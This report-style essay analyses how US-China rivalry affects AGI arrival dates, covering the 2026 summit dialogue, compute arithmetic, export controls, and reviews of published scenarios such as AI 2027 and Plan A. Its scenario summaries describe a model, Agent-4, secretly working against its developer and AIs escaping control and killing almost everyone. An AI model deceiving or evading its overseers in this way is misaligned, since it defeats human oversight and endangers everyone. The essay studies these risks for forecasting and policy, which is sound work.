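Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published its own account. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". It said the next exchange in the dialogue would take place "by November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

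The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), instead lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The list doesn't include the word "superintelligence". The dialogue's American name therefore comes from Trump's preferred wording, and neither text shows that the two leaders discussed superintelligence as researchers use the term.

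The passages on AI contain no promise to slow development or limit any model. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

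It is unclear whether the dialogue has met. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 11 November that the two countries had launched it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. This could mean a first session or just an announcement. The phrase "next exchange" in both September texts suggests that the governments already counted earlier contacts as exchanges, perhaps including Bessent's meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

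Lee identified the main obstacle before the summit. If the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting China's access to the chips it needs, Beijing will ask what that cooperation is supposed to look like.

### Which beliefs are on the record?

| Belief | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The United States is racing China in AI | Documented in the AI Action Plan and in statements by Trump and by leaders of both parties |
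| The race is to AGI | Documented for the 2024 commission, reported second-hand for Biden's officials, and rejected by some of Trump's advisers |
| China wants AI throughout its economy | Documented in the AI+ Initiative |
| Some Chinese companies want to build AGI | Documented in their leaders' own statements |
| Beijing is racing to superintelligence | Inferred from companies' ambitions, attempts to catch up, and the value of the supposed prize |
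| Beijing is not racing in secret | Inferred from its published plans, its shortage of chips and the lack of central control over them |

New Chinese documents would do little to settle the last two rows. An order moving chips and leading researchers from Chinese companies into a single state project would be strong evidence of a race. If China obtained plenty of advanced chips and still left them with its companies and factories, that would be good evidence it had never wanted a race.

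## Does rivalry make AI arrive sooner?

Rivalry with China can change when AGI arrives only if it affects something developers need or must wait for, such as chips, electricity or new ideas. The leading developers are American, so a policy that slowed only China would affect who comes second and how far behind they are, but probably not when the first AGI arrives.

### How much time does extra compute buy?

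Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. A training method that needs half as much compute for the same result doubles effective compute on the same hardware. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5-fold in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5-fold in hardware spending and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency, which gives 11.25, and round down.

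At that rate, a one-off tenfold boost in effective compute puts a developer where it would have been a year later, so it can save at most a year. The general rule is

years saved = log(boost) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The table gives the months saved for three growth rates.

| One-off boost | Growth of 10-fold a year | Growth of 5-fold a year | Growth of 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
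| 2-fold | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 6.25-fold | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 17 | 30 |

The last column applies to chips alone. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is 6.25-fold over two years. A government that obtained 6.25 times as many chips would be two years ahead in chips but only about ten months ahead in effective compute, because two years of normal progress would also have improved the algorithms.

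The compute used to train the largest models has grown roughly fivefold each year. The fivefold column is the right one if better algorithms are mostly a by-product of more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some support for this, suggesting that two changes, both of which help more at larger scale, could account for most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023. If so, a developer with ten times the compute would also get better algorithms from it, and would save up to 17 months instead of 12.

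The tenfold rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts progress in algorithms alone at 2-fold to 6-fold a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the combined rate is 10-fold to 30-fold a year, so a tenfold boost would save 8 to 12 months.

A lasting change in growth can matter much more than a one-off boost. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, the modelled arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2033.

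That four-year delay is probably too long. The model assumes that compute for experiments limits research and that extra researchers, human or artificial, don't help. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic is evidence against this.

### What could a national project add?

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (July 2025), Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. The run would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and two years ahead of trend.

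The run would need about 27 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the power was available. Companies already planned to open gas plants with 8.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first.

A two-year lead in training compute would bring AGI forward by less than two years. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so two years' growth is a 16-fold increase. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that increase equals about 14 months of progress. The actual gain may be smaller, because developers have to run a series of smaller experiments before they can use a much larger machine well. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

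Private companies now spend far more than a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would have cost. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and spending on Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the first four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone.

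Some of this money pays for warehouses and offices. A similar group of five companies, with Oracle in place of SpaceX, was already investing $155 billion a year in 2022. But subtracting that amount still leaves more than two and a half times Apollo's peak.

A government could still speed up AI by concentrating compute in one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when five American cloud companies owned 71%. If the government gave OpenAI all of their chips, OpenAI's compute would grow roughly five- to sevenfold, which would save 8 to 10 months. Berg and Ho used a different method and similarly estimated that pooling alone would save about a year.

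Most of those chips are serving customers, though, and a project that took them would cut off the revenue that pays for the next ones. The gain from pooling may also be shrinking, because OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled.

Public money would matter more if private money ran out. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count spent more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending. But an August 2026 study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. If investors did lose patience, a government afraid of China might guarantee the companies' loans and keep construction going.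 This is probably the most important way public money could make AGI arrive sooner.

### Permits, rules and safety testing

Developers with plenty of money can still lack places to put their chips. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. Electricity is part of the problem. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. American grids typically keep about 15% of their capacity in reserve, while China keeps 80–100%.

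A large data centre takes about two years to build. Suppose faster permits and grid connections cut six months from every project. If chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, six more months of growth would provide 1.6 times as many chips, which saves about ten weeks. Developers would save that time only if they had chips waiting for buildings, but in 2025 the shortage was of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in production were advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's parts together, and a special kind of fast memory. Faster American building permits would not increase the supply of either.

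Lighter regulation probably saves even less time. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which never became law. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the assumption behind it, arguing that clear rules often help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this question is about environmental rules, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

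A simpler reason to expect a small effect is that American developers have faced few rules that make them wait before training a larger model, so removing rules would save little time. Fear of China may have had a larger effect by preventing new rules, such as a mandatory safety review before each large training run, but nobody knows how long those reviews would have taken.

Cutting safety testing speeds up a product's release more than it speeds up AGI, because a developer's staff can use a new model for research while testers are still checking it. A developer could also move chips from safety research to building better models. If safety research uses a tenth of its compute and the developer moves all of that, it has 1.11 times as much compute for everything else, which saves about 17 days. Moving a fifth of its compute would save five weeks. An accident that shut the company down for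 a few months would delay it by far more than either change would save.

### Do export controls slow AI down?

American export controls have clearly reduced the computing power that Nvidia can sell to China. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2023, Nvidia's sales of the H800, a chip it made for China, were equivalent to about 57,000 H100s, more than a fifth of its H100 sales. After Washington tightened the limits, Nvidia replaced the H800 with the H20, which has only 15% of the H100's peak speed. In the last quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 325,000 H20s, equivalent to only 49,000 H100s, or 7% of its combined sales of the H100 and the similar H200. This comparison understates the H20's value for running finished models, which depends less on peak speed.

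Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, called access to advanced chips the most important factor Washington could control. He told the Senate in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that factories made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

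Nobody knows how many months the controls have delayed Chinese AI, because nobody has observed its progress without them. If Chinese developers would otherwise have three times as much compute, the tenfold rule gives a delay of up to about six months.

Making fewer chips for China could even bring the first AGI sooner. Those chips use some of the same scarce memory and packaging as chips for American companies, so Nvidia can make more for American companies when it makes fewer for China. If that gave American developers 10% more compute, they would reach AGI about two weeks earlier.

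Opponents argue that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. In 2025, the Cairo Review described Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain inside China, and cited DeepSeek's progress as evidence that the controls had not worked. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which could raise costs for American manufacturers.

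Huawei so far adds little to the world's chip supply, perhaps 4% of what Nvidia makes in 2026. Adding 4% to one developer's compute would save it about a week. But US export controls may eventually give China a chip industry that Washington can't cut off, and the world would then have more chips than if China had kept buying from Nvidia. This hardly matters for a forecast of AGI by 2030 but might matter a great deal for a forecast of 2045.

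Export controls on China affect which country develops advanced AI first more than they affect when it arrives. But a forecaster who thinks China would otherwise get there first should expect the controls to delay AI's arrival, because they would be slowing the leader.

### Secrecy and sabotage

Rivalry can slow research by stopping people from sharing it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* identifies two big changes. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers published in 2017. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. OpenAI and everyone else could use both immediately. If Google had treated the transformer as a state secret, other laboratories might have lost years.

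If secrecy cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from 3-fold to 2-fold, while hardware and spending grew at the same rate as before, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold. Three years' progress would then take about seven months longer. The 2-fold figure is a guess. Companies also keep secrets from their commercial competitors, so an end to rivalry with China wouldn't bring back open publication.

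Sabotage, which some strategists propose as a deterrent, would cost less time than it first appears if the victim kept receiving chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out what happens when a laboratory stops and later resumes with more compute than it had before. Suppose compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an attack stops all work for one year, and the laboratory would otherwise have reached some milestone t years after the attack. It now gets there after

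log(2.5ᵗ + 1.5) ÷ log(2.5) years

A milestone one year away comes six months late, but one two years away comes only three months late, because by then the laboratory has a much larger stock of chips to make up for the lost work. An attack on chip factories would hurt the victim more than an attack on data centres it can repair, because its stock of chips would stop growing.

### A war over Taiwan

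A war could stop that growth for everyone. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, although some production has moved to the United States. The United States also depends on Taiwan indirectly. Apricitas points out that the computers it imports from Mexico mostly contain Taiwanese chips, and that Mexico's imports from Taiwan roughly quadrupled in a year, to an annual rate of $80 billion.

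Suppose a war cut off new chips for two years but left existing data centres running. Effective compute would normally grow a hundredfold in that time. If only algorithms kept improving, at threefold a year, it would grow ninefold, about as much as in one ordinary year, so AGI would arrive about a year late. If algorithms can't improve without more compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, the delay would be the full two years. It would be longer if the fighting destroyed chip factories, because new ones take years to build.

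Ferguson and The Cairo Review warn that fear of an American lead could make such a war more likely. If rivalry raised the chance of war before AGI by five percentage points, and the war delayed AGI by one to two years, the average delay would be about three to five weeks. Forecasters should include this risk as a small chance of a very long delay rather than use the average.

### How much of the pace would remain without China?

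Most AI investment would probably happen even without rivalry with China, because the companies have enough other reasons to hurry. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that a 2.7-fold increase in AI's productivity would be enough to make the industry's planned investment profitable. Their model assumes that companies care only about profit, so it can't detect any spending caused by fear of China. But it does show that the pursuit of profit could explain the whole boom.

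The race to build data centres also suggests that American companies are competing with each other, not just with China. Since August 2024 the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI lists sites used by Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among those that have held it. An American company that wanted only to stay ahead of China could have stopped building well before data centres reached this size. Direct government spending has been far smaller. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion request for AI in 2024 was less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

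The timing of the investment boom alone can't separate the effect of a sharper rivalry from the effect of ChatGPT's popularity. Five large American companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, then $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Talk of a race began in Washington years before the boom, but the Biden administration's chip controls and ChatGPT came within weeks of each other in late 2022.

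Growth in chip capacity is a slightly better test. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth slowed while talk of a race to AGI was spreading in Washington, but it should have sped up if that talk were its main cause.

Race talk may still have had an effect. The surge in 2023 followed ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's H100, and such rapid growth was unlikely to last. Without race talk, growth since 2024 might have been twofold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Over three years, that would have roughly halved the number of new chips each quarter, a delay of three to four months by the tenfold rule. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

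Chip shortages further reduce the effect of rivalry. During a shortage, every chip has several willing buyers, so if a company stopped buying the chips it buys out of fear of China, other companies would buy them to serve their customers. The total number of chips sold would hardly change until supply caught up with demand.

A real improvement in relations between the US and China would be a better test than any of these. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will invest about $1.1 trillion in 2027. If the two governments ended their rivalry over AI and the companies still invested that much, it would be hard to argue that the rivalry had been driving their spending.

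## How do published scenarios use the race?

A scenario describes one possible future as a story with dates. It has to include details that a timeline can leave out, such as when China speeds up its AI development and whether anyone is willing to stop. Four documents from 2025 and 2026 handle these points differently.

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess about the near future. Anthropic's *2028*, from May 2026, describes one future the company wants and one it fears. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, examines how AGI might shift power between the two countries. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is subtitled *Plan A* because Kokotajlo's team is recommending a course of action, not predicting one.

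| Document | What the two sides believe | Lead | What the race changes | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Both come to think AGI is close and the winner will dominate | Six months, then two | Americans dare not stop | Superintelligence in December 2027, or April 2028 if they slow down |
| Anthropic | Both want to lead in AI | 12–24 months, or only a few | Who sets the rules | Transformative AI by 2028 either way |
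| CNAS | American companies aim for AGI, and Beijing has mixed aims | Left open | Who gains or loses power | No estimate |
| Plan A | Both fear losing control, and China also fears losing the race | A tie, by agreement | A deal ends it | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |

Only in Plan A do relations between the two governments move the date by years.

### Why does nobody stop in *AI 2027*?

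In *AI 2027*, the leading American AI company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its main Chinese competitor is DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind. China's leader has always preferred factories to software companies, but his advisers persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He starts to nationalise AI research, makes the companies share their discoveries, and builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. More than 80% of China's new chips go there.

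China still lags in algorithms, so its spies plan to steal an OpenBrain model. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards, so they wait for a better model instead of taking the current one. In February 2027 they copy Agent-2, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

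Even with the stolen model, China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August 2027 and moving at half its pace, mostly because it has fewer chips. AI now makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25 times faster, so two months are worth about four years of ordinary work. This is why officials in the story think a two-month lead could be decisive.

In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and wants to stop using it. Others reply that the evidence is only circumstantial and that DeepCent is just two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead and "with it, control over the future". In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide, and the story follows a separate branch for each choice.

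In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could overthrow his government, and his researchers have convinced him that AI might escape human control, so he offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

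In the other ending, the vote is 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and trains a model whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its whole lead by switching. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the chips of five other American companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement, but the two governments don't settle on any. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, this time apparently under human control.

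The choice determines whether humanity survives, but it moves the date by only four months. OpenBrain would probably have automated its research even without DeepCent, since it also has American competitors 3 to 9 months behind. The race with China affects the date mainly by ruling out a long pause. Without a foreign rival, the committee might have shelved Agent-4 for a year. Fear of China causes some acceleration even in the slowdown ending, where the chips are moved to OpenBrain to protect the lead.

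None of these dates is a median forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because each considered it one of the most likely years for AI to take over coding, but their median dates were somewhat later. They also based the story partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are weak evidence about how real officials would behave.

Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people, including Vice President Vance, have read *AI 2027*, so the story may itself affect what governments believe about the race. The direction of that effect is hard to say, because the theft in the story may make some readers want to develop AI faster, while the ending may make others want a treaty.

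### What would a longer lead be good for?

A two-month lead is too short for much safety work but long enough that nobody wants to give it up. Anthropic proposes making the lead much longer.

In the first of Anthropic's two futures, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and blocks distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is still growing. When an American lab makes a big advance that year, China can't match it until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and the United States can press China for concessions on AI rules and trade.

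In the second future, Washington does nothing more or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's economy and armed forces adopt AI faster than those of the United States, and China sells cheap data centres to poorer countries. It gains the advantage even though its models are slightly worse. This resembles Jeffrey Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, although Anthropic still ranks the quality of models first.

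Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months, but its compute figures allow a rough check. It cites a study which found that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much AI compute as China. That advantage amounts to a lead of about 12 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or about 18 months if it grows fivefold, and both figures fall within Anthropic's range.

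But the gap in chips is already about that large. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned roughly 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies together, by Epoch AI's estimates, yet the best downloadable Chinese model was only 93 days behind in early December. Anthropic would say that Chinese laboratories keep up through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and that its policies would end all three. But if they keep up mainly through their own research, or through methods that American companies publish, stricter controls would gain the United States much less than a year.

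The controls would hold back Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic also asks the government to promote exports of American AI, which it sells. In neither of the paper's two scenarios does an American company lose control of its AI or do both countries slow down. Anthropic's commercial interest may help explain why these futures are missing, though it doesn't make the paper wrong.

The paper also leaves out how China would react to falling two years behind. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders see a widening American lead and think about invading Taiwan. The situation is nearly the same in both documents, and the opposite conclusions come from different guesses about how Beijing would respond. Someone who accepts Anthropic's estimate of a 12-to-24-month lead therefore still has to decide whether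 China would tolerate it.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" instead. It still argues that a close contest is dangerous, since companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without enough testing. As evidence that Chinese laboratories already take less care, it reports that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety results by 2025. A laboratory can run tests without publishing the results, so this measures openness as much as care. A long lead might allow American companies to slow down, but Anthropic doesn't ask them to. Transformative AI arrives by 2028 in both of the paper's scenarios, and American policy affects only how far behind China is at that point.

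The CNAS paper begins where Anthropic's ends, with the question of what a country can do with a lead. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already here, on the grounds that analysts have studied the technology's path much more rigorously than its effects on the two countries' rivalry. Because the paper doesn't judge whether or when AGI will arrive, it is useful to people who disagree about timelines but is not evidence for an early date.

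The paper lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control of the AI, and political effects. These can hurt a country as well as help it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States beats China in economic and military power, then loses control of its AI and is destroyed. A country might also gain little from building AGI first if AGI does some valuable task no more cheaply than existing methods.

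CNAS divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The scenarios differ most in how long only one country has AGI. With the two-month lead in *AI 2027*, this phase would last a few months, while in Anthropic's preferred future it could last one or two years. The longer it lasts, the more the leader can do with AGI, and the more reason the other country has to interfere. CNAS advises Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and Chinese planners could hold the same exercise about the United States.

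A government might also not know which phase it is in if AGI arrives gradually, or inside a company that keeps it secret. The government could then attack a rival that was still years from AGI, or negotiate as an equal with one that already had it.

CNAS's account of China's beliefs falls between the other documents' accounts. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI development as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so.

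### Could a deal delay superintelligence by ten years?

Plan A starts in a world like that of *AI 2027*, on course for superintelligence in 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good decisions in the scenario, while every other country behaves as it realistically would, including cheating when it benefits from doing so.

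In the late 2020s, a series of alarming new models convinces the American president that AI is slipping out of control. Slowing down alone would let China get ahead, so the president proposes a verified slowdown, in which both countries develop AI more slowly and each can check that the other complies. China accepts because it has similar fears and is behind in the race, so a tie would be an improvement.

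The two governments don't trust each other, and the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. It has three main steps:

1. They take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, and all of these are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Inspectors from both sides check that the chips go only to licensed customers.
2. They find the existing chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
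3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment shows each side what the other's computers are doing. Engineers would need another one to two years to get this equipment ready.

Because monitoring reveals cheating but doesn't stop it, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter it. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. A government that broke the deal would lose the computers it needed to benefit from breaking it.

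Companies would keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Development would stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as good as the best human experts. Enormous numbers of copies of that AI, running in guarded data centres, would then spend years working out how to make superintelligence safe. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

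This pace is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project expects the average person's real wealth to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. Anyone who doubts that AI could produce such growth would also see little need for the treaty.

The project gives three reasons not to wait past 2040. First, treaties break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, training takes fewer computers over time, so a dangerous AI might eventually need only a few scattered ones that no inspector could find. Third, China might use the missing 1.5% of its chips to build a military AI in secret, which the project thinks would take more than a decade.

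That last estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the secret project has a hundredth of the compute that a leading developer has today. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it can match today's leader in about four years without adding chips. It would take ten years if algorithms improved only about 1.6-fold a year. A project with so few chips would make discoveries slowly, but it might be able to use the legal laboratories' discoveries. The estimate could still be right, because matching today's leader isn't the same as building a decisive weapon, but the margin may be smaller than it sounds.

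Forethought describes a related problem it calls "dry tinder". While the deal limits what AI can do, the inputs to an intelligence explosion, such as chips, continue to accumulate. If the world's chip capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, for example, it would be about 100 times as large after five years. If the deal then collapsed, AI might improve far faster than it would have without a deal. How much this matters depends on how high the risk would have been without the deal. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one adds little risk. But if the risk was only 10% because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the deal could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

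Plan A addresses this by having the chips destroyed if the deal fails, so the whole plan depends on a threat that nobody has tested. Each country would also have its most valuable computers where the other could disable them. Mazarr warned of a hair trigger in deterrence by sabotage, and his warning seems to apply here too, because a government that expected the deal to fail would want to act first.

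The political objection may be harder to answer. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that verification doesn't settle which country ends up stronger. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would make the deal attractive in Beijing and probably unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would appeal to Washington but probably be unacceptable in Beijing. A similar proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists leaks of sensitive information and losses for industry among its drawbacks.

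For the United States to agree to a deal with China, it would have to fear losing control of AI more than losing its lead. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's team wrote to describe what it thought would happen, the President turns down a deal that China offers. The United States proposes a deal in the team's account of what it thought should happen.

A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement adds that politicians may not connect AI safety with China at all, and that a government frightened enough to sign such a treaty would probably take over the AI companies. Other critics called chip tracking a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that people in Silicon Valley tend to imagine that only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary regulation. That answer is fair for licensing chip factories,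 but it is much less ordinary to let foreign inspectors monitor what every large data centre computes.

### How has *AI 2027* held up?

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario twice. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In mid-2026 the project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, for example, a year in the scenario would take 16 months. The second grading left out some of the older predictions, so the rise doesn't show that AI sped up by that much.

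The project thinks it got some facts about China roughly right. It still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute, and the six-month gap is close to one index's estimate of four months. It also doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic are as secure as it had assumed OpenBrain would be, so the theft is no less plausible than before.

But the Chinese national push that *AI 2027* places in mid-2026 had not happened. The project concedes that its members aren't experts on China, but reasons that they would probably have heard if the government had merged the country's AI projects and made chips a priority. The simplest explanation, given in Chan's testimony *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), is that Beijing isn't aiming for AGI. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* shows the same pattern. A scorecard for the essay, also titled *Situational Awareness*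 (2026), finds that the essay's clearest error was to expect open models to fade, which weakens his case about China more than his technical one.

The technical predictions for 2025 and 2026 did better because Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. Many people contribute to those trends, so a single decision is unlikely to break them. The national push depended on one leader changing his mind, and there was no trend to extend.

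The push could also be late rather than wrong. If Chinese leaders respond to what AI can do rather than to the calendar, slower AI progress should delay their decision. The story puts the push about 15 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, that becomes 17 to 21 months, or between September 2026 and January 2027. The push was barely overdue at the project's second grading. As of December 2026, there is still no sign of Beijing taking central control of the country's chips. If that remains true in the second half of 2027, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

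American companies have kept to most of the predicted pace without the threat of a Chinese crash programme. This fits the other evidence that competition with each other is enough to sustain their pace. But this is a weak test, because the scenario's Chinese push has little effect on American behaviour until the theft in February 2027.

The missing push matters more for the story's central choice, which is whether OpenBrain pauses. Its leaders refuse because one Chinese company, with nearly all of China's chips and a stolen model, is two months behind. If those chips stayed divided equally among five companies, each would have a tenth of OpenBrain's compute instead of half. Even with the same stolen model, a company that size would probably fall further behind once research depended on running AI. OpenBrain's nearest rivals would then be American, and the US government could order them to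 pause too, without a treaty.

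## How should a forecast of arrival dates account for rivalry?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, clarified that its forecast dates assume AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government stepping in to slow it down. The project's earlier documents had implied that the dates already allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had given the matter little thought, and some had assumed no slowdowns. Before August, readers comparing two of the forecasters' dates therefore couldn't tell whether the forecasters disagreed about AI or only about politics.

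A date that assumes nobody will slow AI development is a useful but conditional forecast. An unconditional forecast also allows for the chance that the assumption fails. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 if nobody slows it down, and there is a 60% chance that nobody will. Futures without a slowdown then contribute 30 percentage points (50% of 60%) to the overall chance of arrival by 2032. The other 40% of futures could contribute anything from 0 to 40 points, so the overall chance is between 30% and 70%.

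### What do the dates published in 2026 assume?

The project forecasts several milestones. The superhuman AI researcher comes after the Automated Coder and is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

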